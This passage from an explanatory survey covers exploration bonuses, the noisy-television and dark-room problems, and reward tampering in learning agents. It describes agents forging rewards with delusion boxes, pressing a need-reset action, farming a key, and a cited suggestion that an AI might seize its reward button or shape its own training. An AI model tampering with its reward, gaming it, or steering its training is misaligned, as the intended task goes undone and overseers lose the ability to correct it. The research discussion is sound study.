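Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from the result. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help falls to zero. Mentee is only as safe as the mentor's choices, and it is not guaranteed to find anything better than what the mentor does.

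### Stopping, narrowing and acting at random

The agents described so far stop exploring when they calculate that the drawbacks of exploring outweigh what they might learn. They would explore again if the result changed.

A trained policy can also narrow to fewer actions without estimating the value of information. Many learning methods make an action more likely whenever it brings more reward than usual, so an early success can crowd out other actions before the learner has enough evidence about them, even if that success earned far less than the maximum reward. Better estimates of the value of information would not help a learner that doesn't use them. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, cites a case in which training locked language-model agents into rewarding strategies before they had found safer ones.

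Acting at random is different from exploring, because an agent can try many things without learning anything useful. In Metoyer's experiments, small agents with an easy way to tamper with their reward kept acting almost at random and hardly ever solved the task.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) uses a thought experiment to distinguish activity from learning. An agent doesn't know whether or when an alarm will ring, and at the start it must choose permanently between two modes. "Inspection" reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. "Play" keeps the display active but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ever ring. The inspecting agent sees a blank display from then on, yet it has learned everything the playing agent could learn and more. Exploration should therefore be judged by the evidence an agent acquires, which may include evidence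 about things it never does.

For this reason, *policy entropy*, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices, is a poor test of exploration. A robot that maps a house room by room in a fixed order has zero policy entropy, although it learns something at every step. Conversely, one of the knowledge-seeking agents that Aslanides and colleagues tested wandered at random once it had nothing left to learn, because all its actions were then equally good. A reward maximiser with a perfect delusion box might wander in the same way, with most of the house still unexplored.

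## Rewards for curiosity, and how agents exploit them

A designer who wants a reward maximiser to keep exploring can pay it to explore. The agent's own program generates this payment, known as an *exploration bonus* or *intrinsic reward*. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the agent learns from the sum

rₜ = eₜ + iₜ

where eₜ is the ordinary reward for the task and iₜ is the bonus.

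### What to pay for

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited its present state, s:

iₜ = 1/√n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of visits. The household robot would get a bonus of 1 for entering the bedroom for the first time, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. Counting works on a small board, but a robot with a camera rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be 1. *Pseudo-counts* deal with this by using a model of how likely each image is, so that an image resembling earlier ones counts as partly familiar.

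A second kind of bonus rewards prediction error. One version is the *surprisal* of the next observation,

iₜ = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ)

where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to the observation xₜ₊₁, given the previous observation and the action. An outcome that the model considered certain earns nothing, and an unlikely one earns a lot. Many programs use the squared distance between the predicted and the actual observation instead.

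An *information gain* bonus rewards changes in the agent's beliefs. If w(ν) is the agent's credence in hypothesis ν before an observation and w′(ν) is its credence afterwards, the bonus is

iₜ = Σ w′(ν) log [w′(ν)/w(ν)]

summed over all the hypotheses. This sum is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the new beliefs from the old. It is zero if the observation leaves every credence where it was.

Any of these can give an agent a reason to explore even after it has forged its task reward. Suppose the robot gets 1 per step by leaning on the scale and expects an average of 0.5 in the bedroom, which it has never entered. With a count bonus, its first step in the bedroom is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 on average. If it has already spent 99 steps in the hall, another step there is worth 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so it leaves the scale and goes to the bedroom. But this works only if the robot can't tamper with the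 bonus too. If it can overwrite the sum rₜ in memory, it controls both the task reward and the bonus. Even without changing its own program, it may find something that keeps earning the bonus without teaching it anything.

### The noisy television

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, with prediction error as their only reward. Without ever receiving the game score, the agents scored higher than an agent acting at random in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the program encoded the images. In Breakout, hitting more bricks leaves more complicated patterns of bricks to predict. The researchers suggest that game designers lay out their games to reward curiosity, which would make games an unusually easy test of curiosity-driven agents.

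The next experiment used a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned 1 and everything else earned 0. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

To test a well-known thought experiment, Burda and colleagues put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They wrote that this "drastically" slowed learning, and they reported the slowdown as learning curves, not as a single figure. With enough training, some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the result more starkly, with an agent that switches channels forever instead of moving.

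The same paper also reports an unintended trap. In a standard set of maze levels, the available actions happened to include firing a weapon. An agent with a prediction-error bonus learned to earn its bonus by firing until it ran out of ammunition.

The agent stays at the television because practice can't make random channels predictable. If there are 1,024 equally likely channels, even a perfect model gives each one a probability of 1/1,024, so every switch earns a surprisal bonus of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, no matter how many came before. An unfamiliar corridor may earn more at first, but its bonus falls as the agent learns what is there. In general, once the model is perfect, the average bonus equals the outcome's *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable it inherently is, so the agent will look for the most random thing it can find.

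Burda and colleagues point out that an agent will respond in the same way to events that aren't truly random if its model is too weak to predict them or if they depend on facts it can't observe. For example, a household robot might sit by the window and watch traffic.

### Taking the noise out of the bonus

*Random network distillation* rewards the agent for seeing new things without requiring it to predict what it will see next. A neural network with random, fixed weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers. The second network makes large errors on images unlike any it has trained on, so its error can serve as a bonus for novelty. Since the first network always gives the same output for the same image, the bonus for watching a television with ten fixed pictures would soon shrink, even if the agent couldn't predict which channel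 came next.

Burda and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent that received only the bonus consistently found more than half of the rooms, and the best agent that also received the game's own rewards often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

However, a television that shows fresh static never repeats a picture. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this with an agent that carried a television around the maze and could watch a new image of white noise at any time. Random network distillation still gave its largest bonuses for watching. An agent using the paper's own method, which rewards surprises that differ from earlier ones, was less distracted, but the television still attracted it more than anything else. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) raises the separate difficulty that, unlike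 with a count bonus, nobody can predict how quickly the bonus will shrink with repeated visits, because that depends on how the second network learns.

Another approach is to estimate how noisy each outcome is and subtract that from the prediction error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) did this in a small gridworld where one action replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. The noise greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary prediction-error agent visited but barely affected the corrected agent. Without the noise, the two explored about equally well. The correction depends on estimating the noise accurately, because an agent that mistakes a difficult pattern for noise would lose its reward for studying that pattern.

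*Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) instead rewards errors in the agent's estimates of future reward. Static then matters only if it affects the agent's return. This is a sensible filter for an honest agent, but it fails for one that has tampered. If the robot has forged a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.9, it will learn that every state is worth 10. The error it measures at each step is then

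1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0

and the bonus disappears everywhere, including in rooms the robot has never seen.

### The dark room

Rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise has the opposite weakness. In neuroscience, the *free energy principle*, developed mainly by Karl Friston, holds that living things act to keep their sensory surprise low over time. Critics object that an animal could do this best by finding a dark, silent room and staying there. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does much the same when it programs its delusion box to show endless zeros.

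*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) replies that the objection misunderstands "surprise", which depends on what the creature's model leads it to expect. Evolution and experience give animals expectations, such as that their blood sugar will not fall too low. Most animals would therefore find being shut in a dark room very surprising, though *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) accepts that a bat might not find it surprising.

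In 2020, Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. They argued that hunger in a dark room is perfectly predictable, and quoted the philosopher Colin Klein's prediction for someone lying there: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If the person predicts their hunger accurately, they have no prediction error to reduce by getting up.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answered that goals are predictions that an agent holds with high *precision*, meaning it gives them great weight. Some of these predictions, about the state of the body, are innate, and others come from habit or other people. As Sun and Firestone summarise this view in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, such an agent optimistically predicts a full stomach, then acts to make the prediction come true. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) also replied, in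 *Curious Inferences*, that an agent that minimises its prediction error over the long term will explore now to be less surprised later, and so will leave the room.

The first reply gets the agent out of the room. If the agent expects to be well fed 99% of the time, finding itself hungry has a surprisal of about 6.6 bits and finding itself fed only about 0.01 bits, so it has good reason to look for food. But the expectation now serves as a utility function, and someone or something has to choose it well. Klein, commenting on the exchange, thought that Sun and Firestone had a point about motivation. He argued that a theory can fit what animals do without explaining how a brain with limited space, speed and energy does it.

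If an artificial agent only expects to *observe* a full stomach or a charged battery, a delusion box can satisfy that expectation by supplying the observation. The agent would leave the dark room and then forge its battery reading, unless it also foresaw the surprises that a flat battery would cause.

### An agent that wants to know

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an ideal agent whose only goal is to explore. It has no separate task reward, so it doesn't need a teacher to decide what counts as success. Orseau proved that, unlike AIXI, this agent is strongly asymptotically optimal by its own standard for certain ways of weighting the future.

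In Ring and Orseau's version, the *knowledge-seeking agent* has the utility function

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the combined initial weight of all the environments that are still consistent with the history h. Each environment is a program that gives one definite response to each sequence of actions, so an observation that some of them failed to predict rules those environments out. The agent wants to rule out as much weight as possible by some fixed step in the future. It therefore looks for observations that its surviving hypotheses disagree about.

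A delusion box does little to help the agent rule out environments. Suppose that the environments containing a box start with a combined weight of 1/8, and that the true environment starts with 1/2¹⁰⁰. If the agent has the box show endless zeros, every environment with a box predicts those zeros, so the agent can't rule out any of them and the remaining weight never falls below 1/8. If the agent lets the true observations through, it can keep ruling out environments and bring the remaining weight down towards 1/2¹⁰⁰.

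Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not "consistently" use the box. An agent that wants to understand its surroundings might well still try the box to see what it does. Their argument covers an idealised agent that plans with full knowledge of the environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of their four agents that pursues its intended goal when it has a delusion box.

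### Noise is not knowledge

The argument assumes that environments are deterministic. If nothing in the world is random, an agent can be surprised only because it doesn't yet know which world it is in. But when the world contains randomness, such as coin tosses or television static, an improbable observation may not rule out any of the worlds the agent could be in. An agent that still seeks improbable observations then has the noisy television problem again.

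Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore defined an agent whose utility is information gain, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The household robot can illustrate the difference. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that the bedroom window is usually open or usually shut. A usually open window leaves dust on the sill on 90% of days, and a usually shut one on 10%. If the robot looks and finds dust, its credence in "usually open" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the gain is

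0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

It gains the same amount if it finds no dust.

| What the robot looks at | Average surprisal | Average information gain |
|---|---|---|
| The sill, first look | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| The sill, once the robot knows the answer | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| A television with 1,024 random channels | 10 bits | 0 |

A robot that seeks surprisal watches the television, while one that seeks information looks at the sill. The sill can't occupy the second robot forever, because the robot began with one bit of uncertainty about the window, and all its looks together can't give it more than one bit of information on average.

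Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. They also showed that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, since an agent in a trap has little left to discover. This makes it more careful than the agents in the previous section that must eventually try everything.

*AIXIjs* demonstrates the difference with three agents on a 10 × 10 board. Two seek improbable observations, and the third seeks information gain. If ξ(e) is the probability the agent assigned to observation e, the utility is −log ξ(e) for the "Shannon" agent and −ξ(e) for the "Square" agent. In the demonstration "Hooked on noise", a tile beside the starting position produces random observations from a set so large that each is less likely than any other observation on the board. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly.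 The information-seeking agent ignored it and explored normally.

The noisy tile was an extreme case, built to defeat the first two agents, but they also explored less on a board without it. That board's only randomness came from its reward dispenser. The table gives the average share of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, over 50 runs:

| What the agent was unsure of | Shannon | Square | Information gain |
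|---|---|---|---|
| Where the only dispenser was | 65.9% | 66.2% | 77.2% |
| What every tile contained | 72.7% | 86.9% | 98.8% |

The information-seeking agent did better than its 77.2% suggests, because in that version it had nothing left to learn from the unvisited tiles once it found the dispenser. Standard deviations across runs in the top row were 20 to 30 percentage points, so the gap there is less certain than the one in the bottom row.

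### When a good measure still gathers too little

Even a reward for information gain depends on how the gain is added up over time. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* compares two policies in a world with four unknown bits, which give sixteen equally likely possibilities. One policy reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three bits one after another and never reveals the fourth. By information gain, the first policy earns 4 bits and the second 3, as one would hope. But if the designer instead rewards the total change in the agent's credences, summed over every step, the ranking reverses. Learning four bits at once raises one credence from 1/16 to 1 and lowers fifteen others to 0, a total change of 1.875. Each bit learned separately produces a change of 1, so three bits earn 3. The second policy earns more while learning less because this reward counts every intermediate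 change in the agent's credences.

The same paper tests several standard bonuses in the alarm world described earlier, where inspection teaches the agent more than playing with a display of random digits and colours. If the agent plans over at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the paper's count-based bonus skips the inspection, because the display keeps producing a wider mix of observations. Both of the *AIXIjs* rewards for improbable observations also lead the agent to skip it, however patient the agent is. *Empowerment*, a reward for influence over one's future observations, has the same effect because the agent's buttons keep changing the display.

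The paper calculates which policies are best under each bonus, so these failures do not come from poor training. A better learning algorithm would only find the uninformative policy more reliably. The paper doesn't show how often real environments have this structure.

Information gain passes the alarm test for any discount factor below 1. But without discounting, inspecting and watching the display both eventually earn two bits, so the agent has no reason to inspect. The paper also proves a more general result: if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some initial weight, the undiscounted sum of its information gains is higher for any policy that explores strictly better. This guarantee doesn't cover the alarm world, because the alarm could ring after any of infinitely many delays.

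### What knowledge-seeking costs

An ideal knowledge-seeking agent that weighs every computable environment is uncomputable. Versions that run on a computer have to consider far fewer environments, and they still need a lot of computation. In *AIXIjs*, the information-seeking agent's planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, so planning takes up to a hundred times as long on a board with ten times as many possible dispenser locations.

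A purely knowledge-seeking agent would also make a poor servant. If the household robot sought only knowledge, it would find out where dust collects and might scatter some to see where it settled, but it would vacuum only if that taught it something.

*AIXIjs* describes a compromise called BayesExp, which maximises reward most of the time but switches to a burst of exploration whenever it expects to gain more than a set amount of information. This would restore exploration in an agent that had tampered with its reward, because forged observations would give it no information during a burst. But it wouldn't make the agent do its job. A robot with a delusion box would set it aside during a burst, map the dust in every room, and then return to its forged reward without cleaning any of them.

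## Whether a learner discovers tampering in the first place

A robot that leaves its delusion box to map the dust and then goes back already knows what the box does, as do most of the ideal agents in the theory. But when a robot learns only by trial and error, training changes its policy in response to what it has done, so if it has never leaned on its scale, no reward has made it more likely to do so.

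### What reward does to a policy

AI safety researcher Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) builds on this difference. It argues that wireheading is unlikely in systems trained by reinforcement learning unless someone can explain how training would make reward their main goal. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

In the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, the program keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. On average, an update changes the score of action a in proportion to

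π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where π(a) is the probability that the policy takes the action, r(a) is the reward it brings, and r̄ is the policy's average reward. Suppose the household robot gets 0.8 for vacuuming and would get 1 for leaning on the scale. If it leans on the scale half of the time, its average reward is 0.9 and the change in the score for leaning is proportional to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If it leans once in a thousand actions, the change is only about 0.0002. If it never leans, the change is zero, however much reward it is missing.

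Turner applies similar reasoning to the computations inside the agent. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can. Just before the reward arrives, its network has been recognising trash and steering towards it, so training strengthens those computations. Training can strengthen a computation such as "do whatever raises the reward" only if it already influences the robot's choices. Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to start choosing actions for their reward early in training, just as he sees no reason to expect a robot in a room with blue walls to start choosing actions because they lead to a blue wall. This argument is weaker for a language model, which has usually been trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed that case.

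People often expect trained systems to want reward because training selects policies that get a lot of it. Turner objects that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that their goal. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red things. Turner recounts questioning the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio after a talk that cited Cohen and colleagues and presented trained agents as reward maximisers. Bengio disagreed with him then, and again when Turner sent him the essay.

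Some learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the best policy. One of them, value iteration, repeatedly updates the estimated value of each state from the values of its neighbours. If a drug on the other side of the world gave a huge reward, these updates would eventually raise the value of every state on the way there, and the agent would end up crossing the world to take it. But Turner points out that these proofs don't describe agents in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

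He also argues that an intelligent agent might deliberately avoid tampering, much as the realistic chess agent refuses to rewrite its utility function. A robot that cares about putting trash away could foresee that pressing a reward button would make it more inclined to press it again, so it would put away less trash. More generally, a model that understands how it is being trained might limit its own exploration to influence what it learns.

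An agent with no interest in reward could still tamper with it. In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop the argument, says such an AI would probably want control of the reward button to prevent unwanted changes to its values. An agent could also press the button by accident early in training, before it has any goals to protect. Turner accepts that training would then make it more likely to press the button again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

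Turner expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, but not as their main motive. He thinks varied training might encourage them to care about it. If an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, each task strengthens different skills, but both could strengthen a habit of thinking about reward.

### The best policy still tampers

Leo Gao's *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* (2022) accepts that a trained policy need not care about reward. Gao doubts that "caring about reward" has a clear meaning for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. For such an agent, reward is just a physical fact, such as the number in a memory register. One policy might aim for a large number in that register just as another aims for clean floors. The first would wirehead without needing any concept of reward.

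Gao disagrees with Turner about how likely learning is to produce policies that tamper with their reward. Gao argues that the policies that get the most reward are the ones that tamper, so a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm should tend to find them. The power of the algorithm that searches for policies can differ greatly from the intelligence of the policies it finds. Whether a system ends up wireheading then depends on how powerful the algorithm is, how easily a policy can tamper, and which kinds of policy the algorithm favours.

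A learner that explores at random is far more likely to discover tampering when tampering is easy. If it has seven actions and one of them tampers, it will tamper about once every seven steps. If tampering takes a particular sequence of ten actions, random attempts will succeed about once in 7¹⁰ (282 million) tries. A learner that could work out the sequence by planning would not have to find it by chance.

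Gao's view also explains why most people don't want electrodes in their brains. The brain's reward circuitry corresponds to the learning algorithm, and the rest of the brain to the policy. The circuitry can't plan to get the electrodes, and the rest of the brain can predict their effect and avoid them. People become addicted when they fail to foresee a drug's effect and the circuitry then changes what they want, and Olds's rats couldn't foresee what their electrodes would do either.

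One commenter on Gao's post objected that an algorithm can strengthen only the behaviour it observes, so if an agent avoids tampering, the algorithm has no tampering to strengthen. The commenter expected this to be true of strong algorithms as well as weak ones. The reply was that the commenter was still imagining a weak algorithm, which makes small changes to the current policy. A stronger one might have its own model of the world and choose which policies to try for the information they would give. It could then try tampering even if the current policy never would.

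In a similar argument in the comments on *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, one commenter thought that agents with a model of the world would avoid every form of tampering if they judged their plans by their present values. Another replied that this depends on what the agent has learned to value. If designers built its value function from a language model, the function might highly rate a command that promised to make the agent feel "really really really amazingly good".

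### Evidence that could separate the views

Turner and Gao could both be right about many systems, because a weak algorithm might never find a way to tamper that a stronger one would find in the same environment.

Good performance on a task can't show what motivates an agent, because agents with different motives can behave identically as long as doing the task well earns reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several such motives. For example, a system might seek reward over a whole episode or only the reward that follows from a single action, and it would usually behave the same way in either case.

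Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. This definition suggests a better test. Researchers could train a system that never tampers, make sure it understands how to, and then offer it this choice. They would have to exclude systems told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. If the system kept choosing the task, that would support Turner's account of what training produces.

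Testing Gao's claim requires varying the learning algorithm while keeping the environment and the reward fixed. More tampering from algorithms that explore more widely or plan better would support Gao. If these algorithms instead produced agents that understood the opportunity to tamper and refused it just as often, Turner's argument would look stronger. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines whether language models' behaviour becomes more sensitive to their beliefs about the grader as training goes on.

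### A tile and a drug

Experiments on small agents test parts of this dispute. In the wireheading demonstration in *AIXIjs*, the agent first explores a maze for the tile that dispenses reward. It plans six steps ahead, so once it is within six steps of the tile that would let it alter its sensors, it abandons the search and goes straight there. After that, every action brings the maximum reward, so the agent has no incentive to do anything useful.

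The agent turned towards the tile before ever stepping on it, so it must already have known what the tile did. The demonstration also can't show whether training would produce a reward maximiser, because the programmers built the agent to be one.

A simpler learner in *AIXIjs*, which used Q-learning and acted at random on 5% of its steps, did much worse. It rarely found the ordinary dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps. This was partly because it could see only whether the neighbouring tiles were walls, so it confused places that looked alike. But a tampering tile in the same spot would have been just as hard for it to find.

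Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for something like addiction in the game Snake. The player steers a constantly moving snake towards seeds, and each seed makes it longer. The game ends when the snake hits a wall or its own tail, so long snakes are harder to steer. The researchers added a "drug" seed that gave a larger reward but made the snake grow faster. An ordinary seed gave 20 points and added one unit of length, while the drug gave 20k points and added u units.

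The board had 64 squares and the snake started with a length of four, so it had room to grow by 60 units. The table shows the most it could earn by filling that space with one kind of seed, leaving out the difficulty of steering and allowing fractions of a seed:

| Diet | Points per seed | Growth per seed | Points from 60 units of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seeds | 20 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Drug with k = 1.5, u = 4 | 30 | 4 | 450 |
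| Drug with k = 6, u = 8 | 120 | 8 | 900 |

Behzadan and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with each version of the drug, and others with a dummy drug that gave neither points nor growth. Each experiment had 20 training runs of up to 22,000 iterations. The agents with a dummy drug scored much higher than the others, which settled into stable but worse habits. Agents with a real drug ate slightly more drugs than ordinary seeds, though the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that these agents were stuck in a mediocre strategy and could have found a better one with more exploration.

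The experiment supports the theory behind it less than it might seem to. Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition that would guarantee addiction, (k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀, where n is the width of the board and L₀ is the snake's initial length. They treat the condition as met, but with k at 6 and γ at 0.9, the left side is about 5.6 and the right side is 60. Meeting it would require k to be above 55. Addiction could still occur, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

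The discount factor may also explain the agents' behaviour. With γ at 0.9, a snake that ate an ordinary seed every six steps forever would value all of its future seeds at about 25 points. A drug worth 120 points would therefore be a good choice, even if it ended the game soon afterwards. The agents may have been doing roughly what maximised their short-sighted objective, while the experimenters measured their total score.

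The drug experiment is closer to reward gaming. Eating the drug isn't reward tampering, because it doesn't interfere with the score. The experiment shows that an attractive immediate reward can come with poor long-term results.

### A reward with a ceiling

Metoyer gave agents an actual way to tamper, but limited what they could gain from it by using a *satiation reward*, modelled on drives such as hunger. An agent had three needs that grew over time, and it earned reward by relieving them, which it could do by seeing a new view, picking up an object, or opening or closing a door.

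In the main task, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small board within 640 steps. It sees only part of the board and chooses among seven actions. Reaching the goal at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/640, so an agent that takes 17 steps earns about 0.98. The satiation reward is added to this and was meant to help the agent learn the steps that lead to the goal.

Each need has a level between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. The total *drive*, D, is the sum of the squares of the three levels, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The satiation reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls:

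rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

If the needs grow faster than the agent relieves them, the reward is negative. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

All the terms in the middle cancel. The drive can't fall below zero, so no policy can earn more than D₀, which is 0.75. An agent can relieve a need repeatedly, but it first loses as much reward while the need grows back. Discounting doesn't raise this limit, because each loss comes before the relief that makes up for it.

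In some runs, Metoyer changed the seventh action, which normally does nothing in this game, so that it reset all three needs to zero. This is input tampering because the needs are the reward function's inputs. Taking this action at the start gives the full reward of 0.75 at once. The proof still holds because zero is one of the values the drive can take.

An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn at most 0.75. An agent that presses the reset once and then takes 17 steps to the goal earns almost 1.58 with γ at 0.99, minus a small loss as its needs grow again. Metoyer checked 200 board layouts and, in the settings with a reset, found a route to the goal worth at least 1.46 on every one. The best routes pressed the reset once or twice and then completed the task.

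### What the agents learned

The agents learned with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Metoyer trained them for two million steps, with 20 separate runs in each setting, each using a different random seed. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

Agents solved the task in 2 of 80 seeds with the reset action and in 71 of the same 80 without it. The table gives the results for slow and fast growth of the needs. "Normalisation" is a common training step that rescales the estimates of how much better or worse than expected each action turned out.

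| Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without reset | Median entropy with reset | Median entropy without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1.878 | 0.067 |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1.935 | 1.138 |
| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 1.844 | 0.290 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1.934 | 0.598 |

After two million steps, the agents with a reset were still acting almost at random. Their policy entropy was close to ln 7, or about 1.946, which is the entropy of an agent that chooses evenly among seven actions. In a second task, where the agent had to unlock a door and pick up a ball, agents with a reset succeeded on 0 of 20 seeds, and agents without one succeeded on all 20.

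The agents in the nine unsolved seeds without a reset (third row) failed in another way. They kept picking up and dropping the key, which Metoyer calls *farming*. Farming is reward gaming, and it doesn't benefit the agent either. When the needs grew even faster, agents that farmed lost more from their other two needs than they gained from handling the key.

The PPO agents pressed the reset more often than chance only at the faster growth rate. Random choice would press it on 14% of steps, while the agents pressed it on 6% to 10% at the slower rate and 19% to 27% at the faster rate. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Their needs stayed low, and they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum satiation reward, but their total return was less than half of what they could have received by completing the task.

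The reset also made the satiation reward harmful. In DoorKey with normalisation on and slowly growing needs, agents solved the task on 11 of 20 seeds without the satiation reward, on all 20 with it, and on only 1 with both the reward and the reset.

### Why they failed, and what restored the task

The agents easily found both the reset and the goal. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode. In 79 of the 80 seeds with a reset, the agent also reached the goal at least once, typically after about 27,000 steps, but PPO then failed to learn to reach it consistently.

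Metoyer offers an explanation but has not tested it. Random pressing already keeps the needs low and earns most of the 0.75, so the satiation reward gives the agent little reason to become less random. Relief also comes often, while an agent acting at random rarely reaches the goal, so relief might outweigh the occasional success when normalisation rescales the estimates. The experiments can't isolate this last effect, because agents trained with neither normalisation nor the satiation reward never learned the task.

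Charging for each press solved the problem if the price was high enough. These runs used slowly growing needs and normalisation:

| Cost per press | Seeds solved | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

On a smaller and simpler board, where Metoyer could calculate the best policy, that policy stopped pressing the reset once the penalty for pressing rose above about 0.011. A penalty of 0.1 is well above this. An agent pressing at random would lose about 9 points per full episode, while the signal can add at most 0.75. Agents learned more slowly with this penalty than without a reset, and in 7 of the 20 seeds they still pressed the reset at least once per episode on average.

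Metoyer wrote down 23 hypotheses before the experiments, and the results did not support nine of them. One was that a cost of 0.1 would fail, with agents still tampering in 17 of 20 seeds and solving the task in only 3. Another was that many agents would partly learn the task and then lose it to tampering, but only 7 of the 77 seeds that reached the goal and later failed showed this decline. The paper's explanation therefore changed from agents forgetting the task to agents never learning it. Metoyer also predicted that normalisation would make repeated pressing more common, but agents pressed repeatedly in every seed with or without it.

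Most of the other failed predictions were about farming. A formula for predicting how often agents would farm did not work. Metoyer expected farming to take hold before agents discovered the goal, but 10 of 20 seeds ended up farming when agents started near the goal, compared with 9 otherwise. Larger satiation rewards were expected to cause more farming when normalisation was off, but agents did not farm at any reward size. Farming was also expected to persist in the second task, and it did not. In a control that rewarded each event only once, the rule for detecting farming mislabelled agents in all ten seeds as farming, when replays showed that they were prolonging their episodes. Agents whose needs kept growing were expected to learn faster, but they learned no faster than agents whose needs stayed constant after relief, so the benefit of the satiation reward seems to have come from rewarding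 the key and the door.

The experiments used two small tasks and one learning algorithm with nearly the same settings throughout. One of those settings gives the agent a small bonus for policy entropy, and Metoyer did not test whether a smaller bonus would have prevented the failure. The reset was always available, which made tampering much easier to find than it would be in most real systems.

A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), tested whether the hand-designed reward had caused the failure. It used a search program to choose twelve settings of the drives, with no reset action available during the search. When agents trained on the chosen reward with a free reset, they again failed to learn properly and did worse than agents with no such reward.

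These results fit Turner's warning against predicting a trained agent's behavior from the policy that would earn the most reward. They don't test the claim that agents which never tamper in training won't come to want to, because these agents tampered from the start. They also limit what one can conclude from Gao's argument. A stronger algorithm might well have found the best policy here, but that policy presses the reset once or twice and then does the task. More powerful search endangers the task when tampering earns more reward than doing the task, which the ceiling on the satiation reward prevented here.

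The failure also differs from an ideal agent's calculated decision to stop exploring, because Metoyer's agents kept trying different actions without learning from the ones that worked. They could have more than doubled their return, and nearly all of them had already reached the goal that would have let them do so. Giving such a learner more opportunities to reach the goal by chance may not help, but penalizing the reset did.

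## Tampering and loss of variety in language models

Metoyer's agents started with random networks and had to press the reset by chance before they could learn anything about it. A language model starts reinforcement learning after it has already learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including programming manuals, test files and people's accounts of cheating on tests. It can come up with a way to tamper that it has never tried, so the low probability of finding a long sequence of actions at random is a poor guide to what it will find.

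### Where the reward comes from

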